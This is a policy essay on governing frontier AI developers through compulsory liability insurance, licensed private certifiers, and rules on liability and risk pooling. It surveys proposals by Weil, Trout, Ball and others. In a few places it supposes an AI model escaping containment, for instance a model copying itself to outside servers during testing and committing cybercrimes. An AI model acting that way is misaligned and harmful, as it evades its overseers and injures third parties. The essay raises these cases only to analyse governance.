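# Insurance requirements and certification as ways to govern frontier AI development

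## How insurance and certification requirements can control access to an industry

An *insurance mandate* is a law that forbids an activity unless whoever carries it out holds a stated amount of cover, usually *liability insurance*, which pays for harm the insured firm causes to others. A *certification* requirement instead calls for a third party's written statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. A firm without the required insurance or certificate may not operate, so the insurers and certifiers that can refuse to provide it partly control who enters the industry. Drivers, building contractors and nuclear reactor operators have long had to show that they could pay for the harm they might cause.

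Several lawyers and policy researchers want to extend such rules to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Some would require these companies to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at risk has to examine their practices. Others would have governments license private certifiers, called *independent verification organisations* or IVOs, to assess developers against safety goals that the government sets. Advocates of direct state control want a public agency to examine developers and have the power to stop a model.

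### Law, contracts and the courts

The simplest way to impose a requirement is by statute. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for motorists in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 study by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Driving without insurance is illegal in those states even if the driver never causes an accident. A statute can also require testing instead of insurance. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed that developers above a set threshold of computing power submit their models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

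Contracts can close an industry to uninsured firms even when no statute requires insurance. Business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they are insured, and banks refuse to lend on uninsured buildings. Nearly all the world's major oil terminals turn away tankers without protection and indemnity insurance, which covers spills, collisions and injuries. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to deny that insurance to tankers carrying Iranian crude. The ships could not unload, so their owners stopped loading, and by CSIS's account Iran's oil exports plummeted. Fire safety also depends partly on pressure from insurers. Private bodies, chiefly the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896, draft model codes that have no legal force until a state or town adopts them. Insurers encourage adoption by grading how rigorously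 each community enforces its code and setting premiums accordingly.

Business partners require insurance only as far as it serves their own interests. A customer asks for proof of cover because it wants to be paid if the supplier's work goes wrong. Neither side represents third parties in that negotiation. The law professor Weil (2026) points out in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that much of the danger from frontier AI falls on third parties, such as a company attacked by a rogue model it neither built nor used.

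A requirement can also bind through liability law. A developer may lawfully operate without a certificate, but it runs a greater risk if someone sues. Under *negligence*, the ordinary rule for accidents, a victim must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable firm would have. A developer can offer its compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, note that existing law already allows this argument. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) goes further, arguing that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through negligence law because American courts consider what practice is reasonable, not just what is common. On that view, a firm that ignores a sound standard cannot excuse itself by showing that its competitors ignored it too.

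The legal protection a certificate gives a developer depends on the statute. Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026 under which a state department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help a developer defend itself in court but won't fully shield it from liability. A failed Californian bill, SB 813, would have given certified developers such a shield. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would not require certification. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report. Weil and Arnold object to broad shields because a protected developer has little reason to take precautions beyond those the law lists.

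Under *strict liability*, a victim need only show that the defendant's activity caused the harm, not that the defendant was careless. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, would apply this rule to frontier developers for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A certificate would be little use as a defence under such a law, because taking care would not free a developer from liability. Insurance would matter more. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that strict liability suits control by insurers because it gives the insured firm fewer grounds to avoid paying. Trout has a commercial stake in the question, as he works for the Artificial Intelligence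 Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover. The Future of Life Institute's summary of its bill lists no duty to insure.

An insurance requirement can only transfer liability that exists. If a legislature ordered every developer to hold $10 billion of cover but courts never held developers responsible, insurers would never pay out and premiums would not reflect risk. Weil and Arnold made this point in criticizing a draft Californian report that praised insurance but barely discussed liability. Bills that never mention insurance can therefore still affect it. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and any such change would give insurers more liability to price.

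### What an insurer does

A firm seeking insurance first submits an application describing its operations, past losses and safeguards. The firm knows more about its own risks than the insurer does, and firms with the greatest hidden risks may be the most eager to buy, a problem insurers call *adverse selection*. The insurer therefore makes its own assessment. Weil suggests that an insurer assessing a frontier developer could look at the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys its models. An insurer that lacks the expertise to do this could hire people who have it.

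*Underwriting* is this assessment and the decision about whether to offer cover, at what price and on what terms. To set the price, or premium, the insurer takes the loss it expects to pay in an average year and adds its costs. It charges more when it has little evidence about the risk. It also sets a *policy limit*, the most it will pay, and a *deductible*, the first part of any loss, which the firm must pay itself. *Exclusions* are kinds of loss that the policy does not cover. One very large claim could ruin the insurer, so it usually buys *reinsurance*, which is insurance for insurers, to pass part of the loss to another company. The reinsurer sets its own terms, and an insurer that cannot reinsure a risk will often decline to cover much of it.

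The policy then sets conditions, which in other industries have included safety committees, checks on suppliers and written programmes for reducing losses. The insurer has reason to keep monitoring the policyholder because its own money is at risk until the policy ends. Weil expects AI policies to last a year and cover all of a developer's operations, including ordinary model updates. A new frontier training run, a public release of model weights, or capabilities beyond those the insurer evaluated would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers already adjust prices to a changing business in workers' compensation, where the employer pays a premium based on estimated payroll and settles the difference at the end of the year.

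If the firm fails to fix a problem, the insurer can raise the premium, refuse to renew the policy or, where the law and the contract allow, cancel it. Under a mandate, a firm that loses cover must stop work unless another insurer agrees to cover it, so the private contract works somewhat like a licence. After an accident, the insurer investigates the claim and pays up to the policy's limit, unless the firm broke the policy's terms. Refusing to pay punishes the firm, but it can also leave victims with only the firm to collect from.

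### What a certifier does

Certification starts from a standard, which may describe a product (a door that resists fire for an hour) or an organisation's way of working (a procedure for recording and investigating faults). The certifier itself needs *accreditation*, which is official recognition that it is competent and independent. In the proposals for AI, a government licence would serve this purpose. The accredited certifier audits the applicant by reading its records, interviewing staff and running or observing tests, and issues a certificate if it finds that the applicant meets the standard. The certificate covers a stated product or activity for a stated period. Between full audits, the certifier carries out *surveillance*, which consists of shorter checks that the firm still complies, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The accrediting authority can withdraw recognition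 from a certifier that passes firms too easily.

Certifiers and insurers may employ the same engineers to ask the same questions, but their assessments create different incentives. Certification is normally pass or fail, so a firm that has comfortably passed gains little from taking more care, whereas an insurer can lower the premium each time it notices an improvement. An insurer that judges a firm too leniently also has to pay claims, while a certifier that makes the same mistake risks its reputation, its licence and, in some circumstances, a lawsuit.

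### Why the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough

The standard argument for requiring firms to carry insurance, even when courts already make them pay for the harm they do, comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). A party is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay in full the damages for which a court finds it liable, and Shavell noted that this can happen to firms as well as individuals. Such a firm can cause more harm than it can pay for, so the prospect of paying damages gives it too little reason to be careful.

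A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. A firm worth $10 billion runs an activity with a 1% chance each year of an accident that could cause $100 billion of harm to other people. A precaution costing $100 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. The example assumes that courts hold the firm liable for all the harm and that the firm cares only about money.

| Whose loss | Amount at stake | Expected yearly loss without the precaution | Expected yearly loss with it | Yearly saving |
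|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| The firm's own | $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| The firm's, if $20 billion were collectable | $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

If a precaution costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.005, society gains an expected $500 million a year. The firm gains only $50 million, because bankruptcy caps its loss at $10 billion, so it does not take the precaution. In general, a firm takes a precaution only if (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *A* is at least *c*, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly chances of an accident without and with the precaution, *A* is the amount victims could collect and *c* is the yearly cost. In this example, *A* must be at least $100 million ÷ 0.005, or $20 billion. Even a court award of the full $100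 billion would not change the firm's decision, because $90 billion of it would go unpaid.

In the model, a firm facing ruin also has a small incentive to spend more on care, because it would lose that money anyway if the accident happened. This lowers the effective cost of care by about $500,000 a year, which is far too little to matter, and the discount shrinks as the accident becomes less likely. Real managers also worry about their reputations and jobs, which may make them more careful than the model implies. Trout adds that pressures such as overconfidence and a race for market share could make them less careful.

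Suppose the law requires the firm to hold $100 billion of cover, far more than any AI insurer offers today, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it, so spending $100 million on the precaution saves the firm $500 million. A little over $10 billion of insurance, on top of the firm's own $10 billion in assets, would also be enough, because the lower premium and the reduced risk to those assets would together be worth more than the precaution costs.

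The firm would not buy that smaller policy voluntarily. The policy would cost about $100 million a year without the precaution, and the firm would still lose everything it owned after a $100 billion accident, so only the victims would benefit. This is why Trout thinks the cover has to be compulsory.

Everything so far assumes that the insurer can see whether the firm takes the precaution and sets the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot see this, it charges the same premium either way. Full cover also protects the firm's own assets, so the firm's saving from the precaution falls from $50 million to nothing. The mandate has then made the firm less careful than it was without insurance. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Shavell (2005) found more generally, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*,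 that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they cannot.

Partial cover does less to weaken the firm's incentive to take care. If the policy stops at $10 billion, the $100 billion accident still wipes the firm out, so the firm keeps its original $50 million incentive to prevent it. Moral hazard still makes the firm less careful about smaller accidents, which the policy pays for in full. A deductible also helps, but it can't exceed what the firm owns. Even a $10 billion deductible, the largest this firm could pay, would only restore the $50 million incentive. Any further incentive has to come from a premium that falls when the firm takes more care.

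A mandate also keeps some firms out. In the example, full cover would cost at least $500 million a year, and a firm whose business earned less than that would have to leave. Weil regards such an exit as the intended result, since the premium reflects harm that the firm was imposing on others, but Shavell warns that financial requirements can undesirably shut out parties with few assets. An insurer that adds a large margin for uncertainty could price out a firm whose work is worth the risk. The law could instead require firms to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause, but the best rule depends on whether precautions make accidents less likely or less severe. Shavell's 2005 model covers the first kind of precaution. Kim and Koh studied the second in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* and found that the best rule could then be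 to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity completely. Frontier developers take both kinds of precaution, such as testing a model before giving it new tools and limiting how far it could spread if it escaped.

### Training, internal use and release

A requirement for frontier AI also has to say what a developer may not do without the required certificate or insurance. It could forbid training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it to customers and the public. Most of the requirements now under discussion in Washington would apply at release, including those in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Senator Maria Cantwell's framework. Cantwell's framework would have independent auditors check a developer's safeguards before it releases a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* (October 2026).

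A requirement that applies only at release does not prevent harm that happens earlier. Trout gives the hypothetical case of a model that, during testing and before release, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Some draft bills do treat the stages separately. Anthropic has circulated a bill under which only a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A law can also set a threshold based on training without requiring permission to train. Under the pending FRONTIER Act, for instance, training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations triggers reporting duties, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes.

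How a requirement is enforced affects which stage it can reach. Customers can refuse an uninsured model only once it is offered to them, but an investor or a data centre owner could ask for proof of insurance before training begins. Liability applies at every stage, but only after someone has been harmed. A yearly policy on all of a developer's operations, like the one Weil proposes, could cover all three stages, provided the insurer learns of each new training run before it starts.

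As of early December 2026, none of these positions is settled law for frontier AI. No American insurance mandate for frontier developers appears to be in force or pending, and Weil observed in July that adding one to the FRONTIER Act would require an amendment. This could change soon, since Democrats plan many AI bills for when they take control of Congress, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

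## The case for compulsory liability insurance

The argument for a mandate starts from insurers' financial stake in assessing risk accurately. Weil argues that an insurer that charges a developer too little loses money on claims, while one that charges too much loses the customer. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has no such stake and may win repeat business by being lenient. Weil would therefore have insurers do the work that rival proposals assign to private certifiers. An insurer could still hire an outside firm to run the tests, but that firm would answer to a client that loses money if the results are wrong.

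Weil's model is car insurance. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians don't choose the cars around them, but insurers pay when a policyholder hits one, so they want the ratings to be right. Weil expects AI insurers to care about third parties for the same reason. But car insurers settle so many claims that they soon find out whether a rating was wrong, while an insurer covering a handful of AI developers against rare accidents might wait years for that feedback.

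Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers stay solvent and follow ordinary conduct rules. Weil says that neither job requires officials to judge which models are safe. However, officials would need some view of how much damage a developer could do in order to set the minimum, and the effect of a mandate depends heavily on that minimum.

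### Pace, cost and missing data

Weil argues that yearly policies, with reassessment after major changes, would address doubts about whether anyone can insure a technology that changes every few months. He also doesn't think cost is a serious obstacle, because an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums in proportion to the risks it creates. This argument applies better to the largest companies than to small developers, which is one reason to limit a mandate to a few firms.

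Insurers lack past AI losses to guide their pricing, but they have covered new technologies in that position before. They insured satellite launches with no history of satellite losses, and in 1957 they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors that had never melted down. Weil says an insurer can set a price it is prepared to stand behind without knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe, and can charge more where the evidence is thin. A developer could reduce that surcharge by letting evaluators test its models, so the surcharge would discourage secrecy. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that AI is easier to test than early reactors were, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live model to look for weaknesses, a practice called *red-teaming*.

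These precedents show that insurers will enter a new market, though often with small policies. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and some underwriters at Lloyd's of London cover losses from chatbot errors. Neither product comes close to covering a catastrophe. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough insurance to cover the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they face.

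### Harms too large for the premium to reflect

Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, because the damages could exceed what even an insurer can pay. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a developer had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster on that scale, the expected loss to society would be $1.6 billion a year. An insurer with $20 billion to lose would face an expected loss of only $2 million a year, so the premium would cover about 1/800 of society's expected loss. Weil says that for risks like this, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

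He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. This weakens his claim that the government can manage without AI expertise. One of his objections to licensed certifiers is that only an expert public body could tell whether they were doing their job, and overseeing the most extreme risks would take similar expertise.

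Weil's main reply is that the same precautions often prevent both kinds of harm. Tighter security against model theft, stronger containment during testing and closer monitoring of AI agents all reduce ordinary claims and make a catastrophe less likely. He points to a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which safeguards and containment failed in ways that could also lead to a far worse outcome. The argument works well for catastrophes that would begin like smaller accidents, but less well for precautions that matter only in a rare disaster, because these save the insurer almost nothing in ordinary claims.

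Weil also wants courts to charge developers for disasters that nearly happened. Suppose a containment failure has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and a 99% chance of causing a small loss. A developer that expects to pay only for the small loss ignores an expected cost of $10 billion. If courts added about $10.1 billion in *punitive damages* (an award on top of compensation) each time the small loss occurred, the developer would face the full expected cost without anyone needing to collect $1 trillion. But the court would have to estimate the 1% probability with as little data as an insurer has.

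### Which problems insurance can correct

Trout defends a mandate on different grounds. In a 2025 paper, he examines when insurance reduces harm compared with liability alone, even though it also creates moral hazard. He says he completed the research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund it. Insurance helps only if something is making a firm take too little care and the insurer both can and will correct it. Trout therefore looks first at what distorts developers' decisions and then at how insurers are likely to respond.

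He sets aside most accidents that hurt a developer's own customers. A chatbot that invents facts drives buyers away, so the developer already has a commercial reason to fix it, and insurers are beginning to cover such failures without a mandate. Developers have less commercial reason to prevent rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because doing so wins few customers.

Trout concluded that developers' inability to pay was not the main problem, although he had expected it to be, and he and Weil had both argued that it was. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a judgment of that size from their own resources, though several AI start-ups probably could not. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would run their companies much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion,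 in cash for a major accident. A disaster on the scale of COVID-19 would still bankrupt any of these firms, and $20 billion of insurance would do little to prevent that.

He thinks other pressures matter more. Developers are racing for market share, which rewards spending on new capabilities ahead of precautions against rare accidents. An insurer doesn't mind which of its policyholders wins, so it can hold them all to the same minimum standard. Safety research is expensive to start and easy for rivals to copy, so each developer does too little of it. An insurer that covers several developers would benefit from the use of that research at all of them.

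Developers also share a reputation. The Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 brought a public and regulatory backlash against the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects a comparable AI accident to hurt careful developers along with the careless one. The company most willing to race ahead is also probably the one that most underestimates the risk. Premiums make that risk a regular expense, which an overconfident founder will find harder to ignore than the remote possibility of an accident.

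Trout offers suggestive evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks: press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence doesn't measure how much care would be enough, or how much more care an insurer would get developers to take.

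Insurers don't always put much effort into assessing and reducing risk. With a small policy, an insurer can set a rough price, wait for claims and adjust. If a disaster might bankrupt the insurer, it has to work out in advance how that disaster could happen. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million receive far more attention than smaller ones. Competition can discourage effort, because once an insurer has paid to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium. Insurers may also find it cheaper to hide evidence of negligence than to prevent accidents, so Trout wants clear rules on who is liable.

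An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one can still charge more as a developer deploys its models more widely, which could discourage firms from expanding too fast. Trout compares compulsory insurance in depth only with liability on its own, not with licensing or direct supervision by the state, so his paper cannot show that insurance would do better than either.

### Two ways to design a mandate

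The details of a mandate could decide whether it changes anything. Trout contrasts a weak design with the one he prefers.

| | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that deploy their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
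| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude many risks, including catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude risks such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Who may provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own captive | Insurers with a high financial strength rating, but no pure captives |
| Likely response from insurers | Compete for customers and wait for claims data | Study the risks in advance and demand precautions, if anyone will sell the cover |

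A *captive insurer* belongs to the firm it insures, and a *pure captive* insures nobody else. Google and Microsoft already use them. If a law accepted captives, the richest developers could comply by moving money between their own companies, and no outsider would examine their work. Smaller rivals would still have to find a willing insurer or go without insurance.

Exclusions could also defeat the mandate. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim. A law that only required developers to hold liability insurance could leave these gaps in place. Premiums would then reflect the cost of lawsuits over bad advice or faulty code, and the disasters that motivated the law would remain uninsured.

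Weil and Trout also differ on when the policy should start to pay. According to Trout, Weil would prefer cover that begins only after the developer has used up its own assets. That limits moral hazard, but the insurer of a very rich company might then have little reason to monitor it. If Alphabet had to lose hundreds of billions of dollars before its insurer owed anything, the insurer would expect almost no claims. A smaller deductible would give the insurer more reason to monitor the developer, but would shield the developer from more of the loss.

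The $2 billion limit is also small compared with the harms Trout has in mind. It is a tenth of the coverage he thinks a single company could buy, and a small fraction of the largest developers' assets. A mandate of that size would do little to ensure that victims of a major catastrophe are fully compensated. If Trout is right, its main value would be to create an institution with enough money at stake to study catastrophic risks and enough power to insist on precautions.

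### A mutual or a forced pool

Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than $500 million of this cover to any one developer. Without another source of cover, the strong mandate would stop frontier development, which he does not want. He proposes that developers form a *mutual insurer*, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they fail to agree on one, the government could compel insurers to share the risk through a *joint underwriting association*, a pool that offers cover ordinary insurers will not sell.

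Trout prefers the mutual because it would return surplus money to its members, which should keep premiums lower, and because it could borrow engineers from the developers. Its members would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to object to a rival's carelessness. They would also vote for its board, which would give developers some say over one another's riskiest decisions. He thinks this would help even if every developer meant well, because the more companies decide independently whether a model is safe to release, the more likely one of them is to make a serious mistake.

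A mutual would need protection from antitrust law, since it would bring competitors together to set common rules. Trout says the McCarran–Ferguson Act, a federal insurance statute, already exempts insurers from much of that law but does not exempt boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer.

A mutual is more independent than a pure captive because any single company would struggle to control its board. Its members could still agree on cheap cover and undemanding conditions. If five developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $400 million, which is not much for companies that raise tens of billions. A forced pool would be more independent of the developers, but Trout expects it to charge more and invest less in preventing accidents.

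A mutual or a forced pool would probably be the only seller of this cover. Trout counts that as an advantage, because a monopoly keeps the benefits of its own safety research and no rival can undercut it. But Weil's argument relies partly on competition. His insurer avoids overcharging for fear of losing the customer, and a developer that had to buy from a monopoly couldn't switch insurers. A mutual that overcharged could return the surplus, but a forced pool would probably need a regulator to control its prices.

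Trout's 2025 paper presents a mandate as the way to create a mutual, but his January 2026 article suggests that the government first encourage developers to form one voluntarily and impose a mandate only if that fails. The later proposal would be easier to adopt, but it relies on developers to share an expense that, by his account, each would rather leave to its rivals.

### Sharing the largest losses

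Other proposals address losses that no single insurer could pay. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, every frontier developer would owe a share of the remainder. Weil supports the idea because it would make more assets available to pay a judgment and give each firm a stake in its rivals' precautions. American nuclear law contains a similar rule for reactor operators.

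Trout doubts that shared liability would be enough, because companies pay only after a disaster. Congress introduced shared liability for the nuclear industry in 1975, but he notes that reactor operators did not set up a mutual insurer or an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. He concludes that companies respond more readily to premiums they pay in advance.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme events. Stetler presents the scheme as an alternative to rigid rules and to licences that depend on predicting what a model will do. Trout's plan, by contrast, leaves routine losses to the ordinary market and reserves the industry's shared insurer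 for catastrophes.

The federal layer would pay victims more reliably than a bankrupt developer could, but it might not make developers more careful. Trout observes that the federal terrorism insurance programme charges essentially flat rates, whatever the risk. If an AI programme did the same, a developer could increase the risk of the most extreme harms without paying a higher premium. Weil also accepts that public money may have to cover losses that private insurers cannot, and points to the terrorism programme as a model.

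Some proposals would draw on other sources of capital. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the largest risks may require a developers' mutual, special liability rules and government support. It also mentions catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to maintain a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has also called for compulsory liability insurance for AI developers.

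### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

The same proposals differ on what a developer should be liable for. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argued for liability rules modelled on those for nuclear power. The developer's liability would be strict, capped and exclusive, meaning that victims could sue only the developer and not the businesses that used its model. These rules would apply only to events that caused, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses, and developers would have to carry insurance for them.

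Strict liability matters especially if there is only one insurer. Under negligence, courts often judge a firm by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A monopoly insurer could then reduce claims by discouraging any safety improvement that might raise the standard for all its policyholders. Strict liability removes that incentive, because the insurer pays for an accident whether or not the developer followed common industry practice. Weil doesn't say in the July essay whether victims should have to prove negligence.

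Exclusive liability makes only the developer liable, so insurers don't have to cover the same disaster several times. If victims could also sue the cloud provider and the company that deployed the model, all three would want insurance, and an insurer that covered all of them might face three large claims at once. With only the developer to cover, insurers can commit more money to a single policy. However, a business that deployed the model recklessly would escape a lawsuit it might have deserved, unless the law made an exception.

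Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. He suggests that raising it much above, say, $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. He also says premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. But he later estimated that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. To cover a $200 billion cap, a developer would therefore need about $180 billion more from its own assets, other developers or the government.

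The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), shares strict liability with Trout's proposal but little else. It sets no cap on damages. If several frontier developers contributed to an AI model, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that developer would have to recover the others' shares. The bill would exempt businesses that deploy the model, but victims could still sue them under other laws, so those businesses would still want their own insurance.

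The bill doesn't require insurance, and one of its clauses could interfere with it. The clause voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to *indemnify* a developer (cover its losses) for liability under the bill. The bill's findings suggest that the drafters wanted to stop developers from passing liability to their customers. But a liability policy is also a promise to indemnify, and the clause makes no exception for insurers. A legislature that wanted to combine the bill with an insurance mandate would be wise to add that exception.

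Insurers would also have to plan for claims that arrive very late. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm over the next five years, and victims would have six years to sue after they discovered an injury, or should have discovered it. A claim could therefore reach court more than a decade after the release. Trout warns that insurers handle such delays badly, because by the time the claims come in it is too late to raise the careless firm's premium, and the firm may no longer exist. Asbestos insurers faced enormous claims decades after the exposures of the 1950s and 1960s. The Future of Life Institute's bill would entitle victims to unlimited damages, but it would not guarantee that anyone could pay them if the developer failed in the meantime.

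## The case for licensed private certifiers

Under compulsory insurance, an insurer would examine a developer to limit its own losses. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different kind of private examiner in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their plan, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice.

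Suppose a government applied this idea to self-driving cars and set a maximum rate of serious accidents per million miles. One licensed regulator might require particular sensors, while another might ignore the hardware and test every software update in simulation. Officials could compare the accident rates of the cars each regulator oversaw and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose cars exceeded the limit. They wouldn't need to know in advance which method was better.

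Officials have much less to compare in frontier AI, because the disasters that worry them most are rare or have never happened. They would have to judge a private regulator by indirect signs, such as near misses, security breaches and tests that another evaluator can repeat.

### Ball's voluntary bargain

The best-known American version makes participation voluntary. Ball (2025) proposed it in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, crediting Hadfield and Clark with the idea of ending the state's monopoly on regulation. He was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. The government would authorise and oversee as many private bodies as it saw fit. A developer that opted in would have to satisfy one of them that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, it would be protected from tort claims (victims' lawsuits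 for injury or loss) when the harm came from a customer's misuse of its model.

If a customer used a certified developer's model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer. But Ball thinks the developer probably should face liability for accidents of its own making, such as a model escaping from its test environment and defrauding strangers. An insurer would therefore still price escapes and similar failures but very little misuse, which puts Ball's bargain in tension with an insurance mandate.

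Ball defends the liability shield by comparing AI with the telephone network and the electricity grid. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes committed with a computer. He argues that AI will support so much human activity that making developers pay for every misuse would mean holding them liable for the harms of civilisation as a whole. Negligence law usually limits a firm's responsibility to harm it could reasonably foresee, but he finds it hard to say what the maker of a human-level intelligence could *not* foresee.

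He also doubts that lawsuits price harm accurately. Most cases are dismissed or settled, so they set few precedents, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Roughly half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers, municipalities and many others unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. A similar shortage under an insurance mandate would legally force any developer that could not get insurance to shut down.

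The comparison with telephones and electricity supports Ball's case less than it first appears to. He acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Under his plan, a developer could opt out of regulation and stay in business, which a phone company cannot do.

The number of developers who opt in would depend on how much they fear being sued. A company that expects courts to throw out claims over customers' misuse would get little in return for the cost and intrusion of certification. The scheme therefore needs a credible threat of liability to attract members, even though it would remove that threat for those who join.

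### Why not a single public agency?

Speed is one of the main reasons to prefer private certifiers. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, and that many legal thresholds failed to capture the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to training after the initial run. A certifier could change its tests without waiting for a legislature or a formal rulemaking. Ball also proposes that certifiers oversee the whole company, including its research practices and internal models, so that oversight would not depend on deciding when an update counts as a new model.

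Private bodies may also find it easier to use new tools. Ball expects that overseeing frontier AI will require frontier AI, and government agencies tend to adopt technology late. He is less sure that the state can't hire experts. He says that fixed pay scales and slow recruitment can make hiring harder, but that by most accounts the British and American AI safety institutes had recruited capable staff.

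Ball worries more about whether Congress would pay for a regulator. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips, had support from both parties but lacked money and relied on outdated computer systems. Ball thinks philanthropists would fund private certifiers generously. This is plausible for a few nonprofits, but certifiers that continuously assess the largest companies would probably need to charge them substantial fees.

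The argument for having certifiers compete is that no one knows which methods work. One certifier might concentrate on attacking models to expose weaknesses, and another on a company's security and chain of command. Ball takes no position on which approach is best and wants them to compete. If a single agency chose a poor test, every developer would have to take it. But certifiers would also compete on cost, and a developer may prefer whichever one asks least of it. Ball accepts that the system would need safeguards against this race to the bottom.

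Ball also argues that a central regulator would give lobbyists one place to apply pressure. Along with AI companies, doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies would have reason to lobby it, since they all stand to lose work to AI. Those professions and media companies could press the agency to slow AI down, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review a model's output. Ball wants elected legislators to settle such conflicts in the open. But his plan would not end the lobbying, since the government would still choose which certifiers to authorise and could face the same pressure over that choice.

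Certifiers could also pass information between rival developers. Developers risk an antitrust investigation if they share safety research directly, and they may not confide in an agency that could use the information against them. Ball thinks they would trust a neutral private body more readily, and cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that had already arranged an information-sharing agreement.

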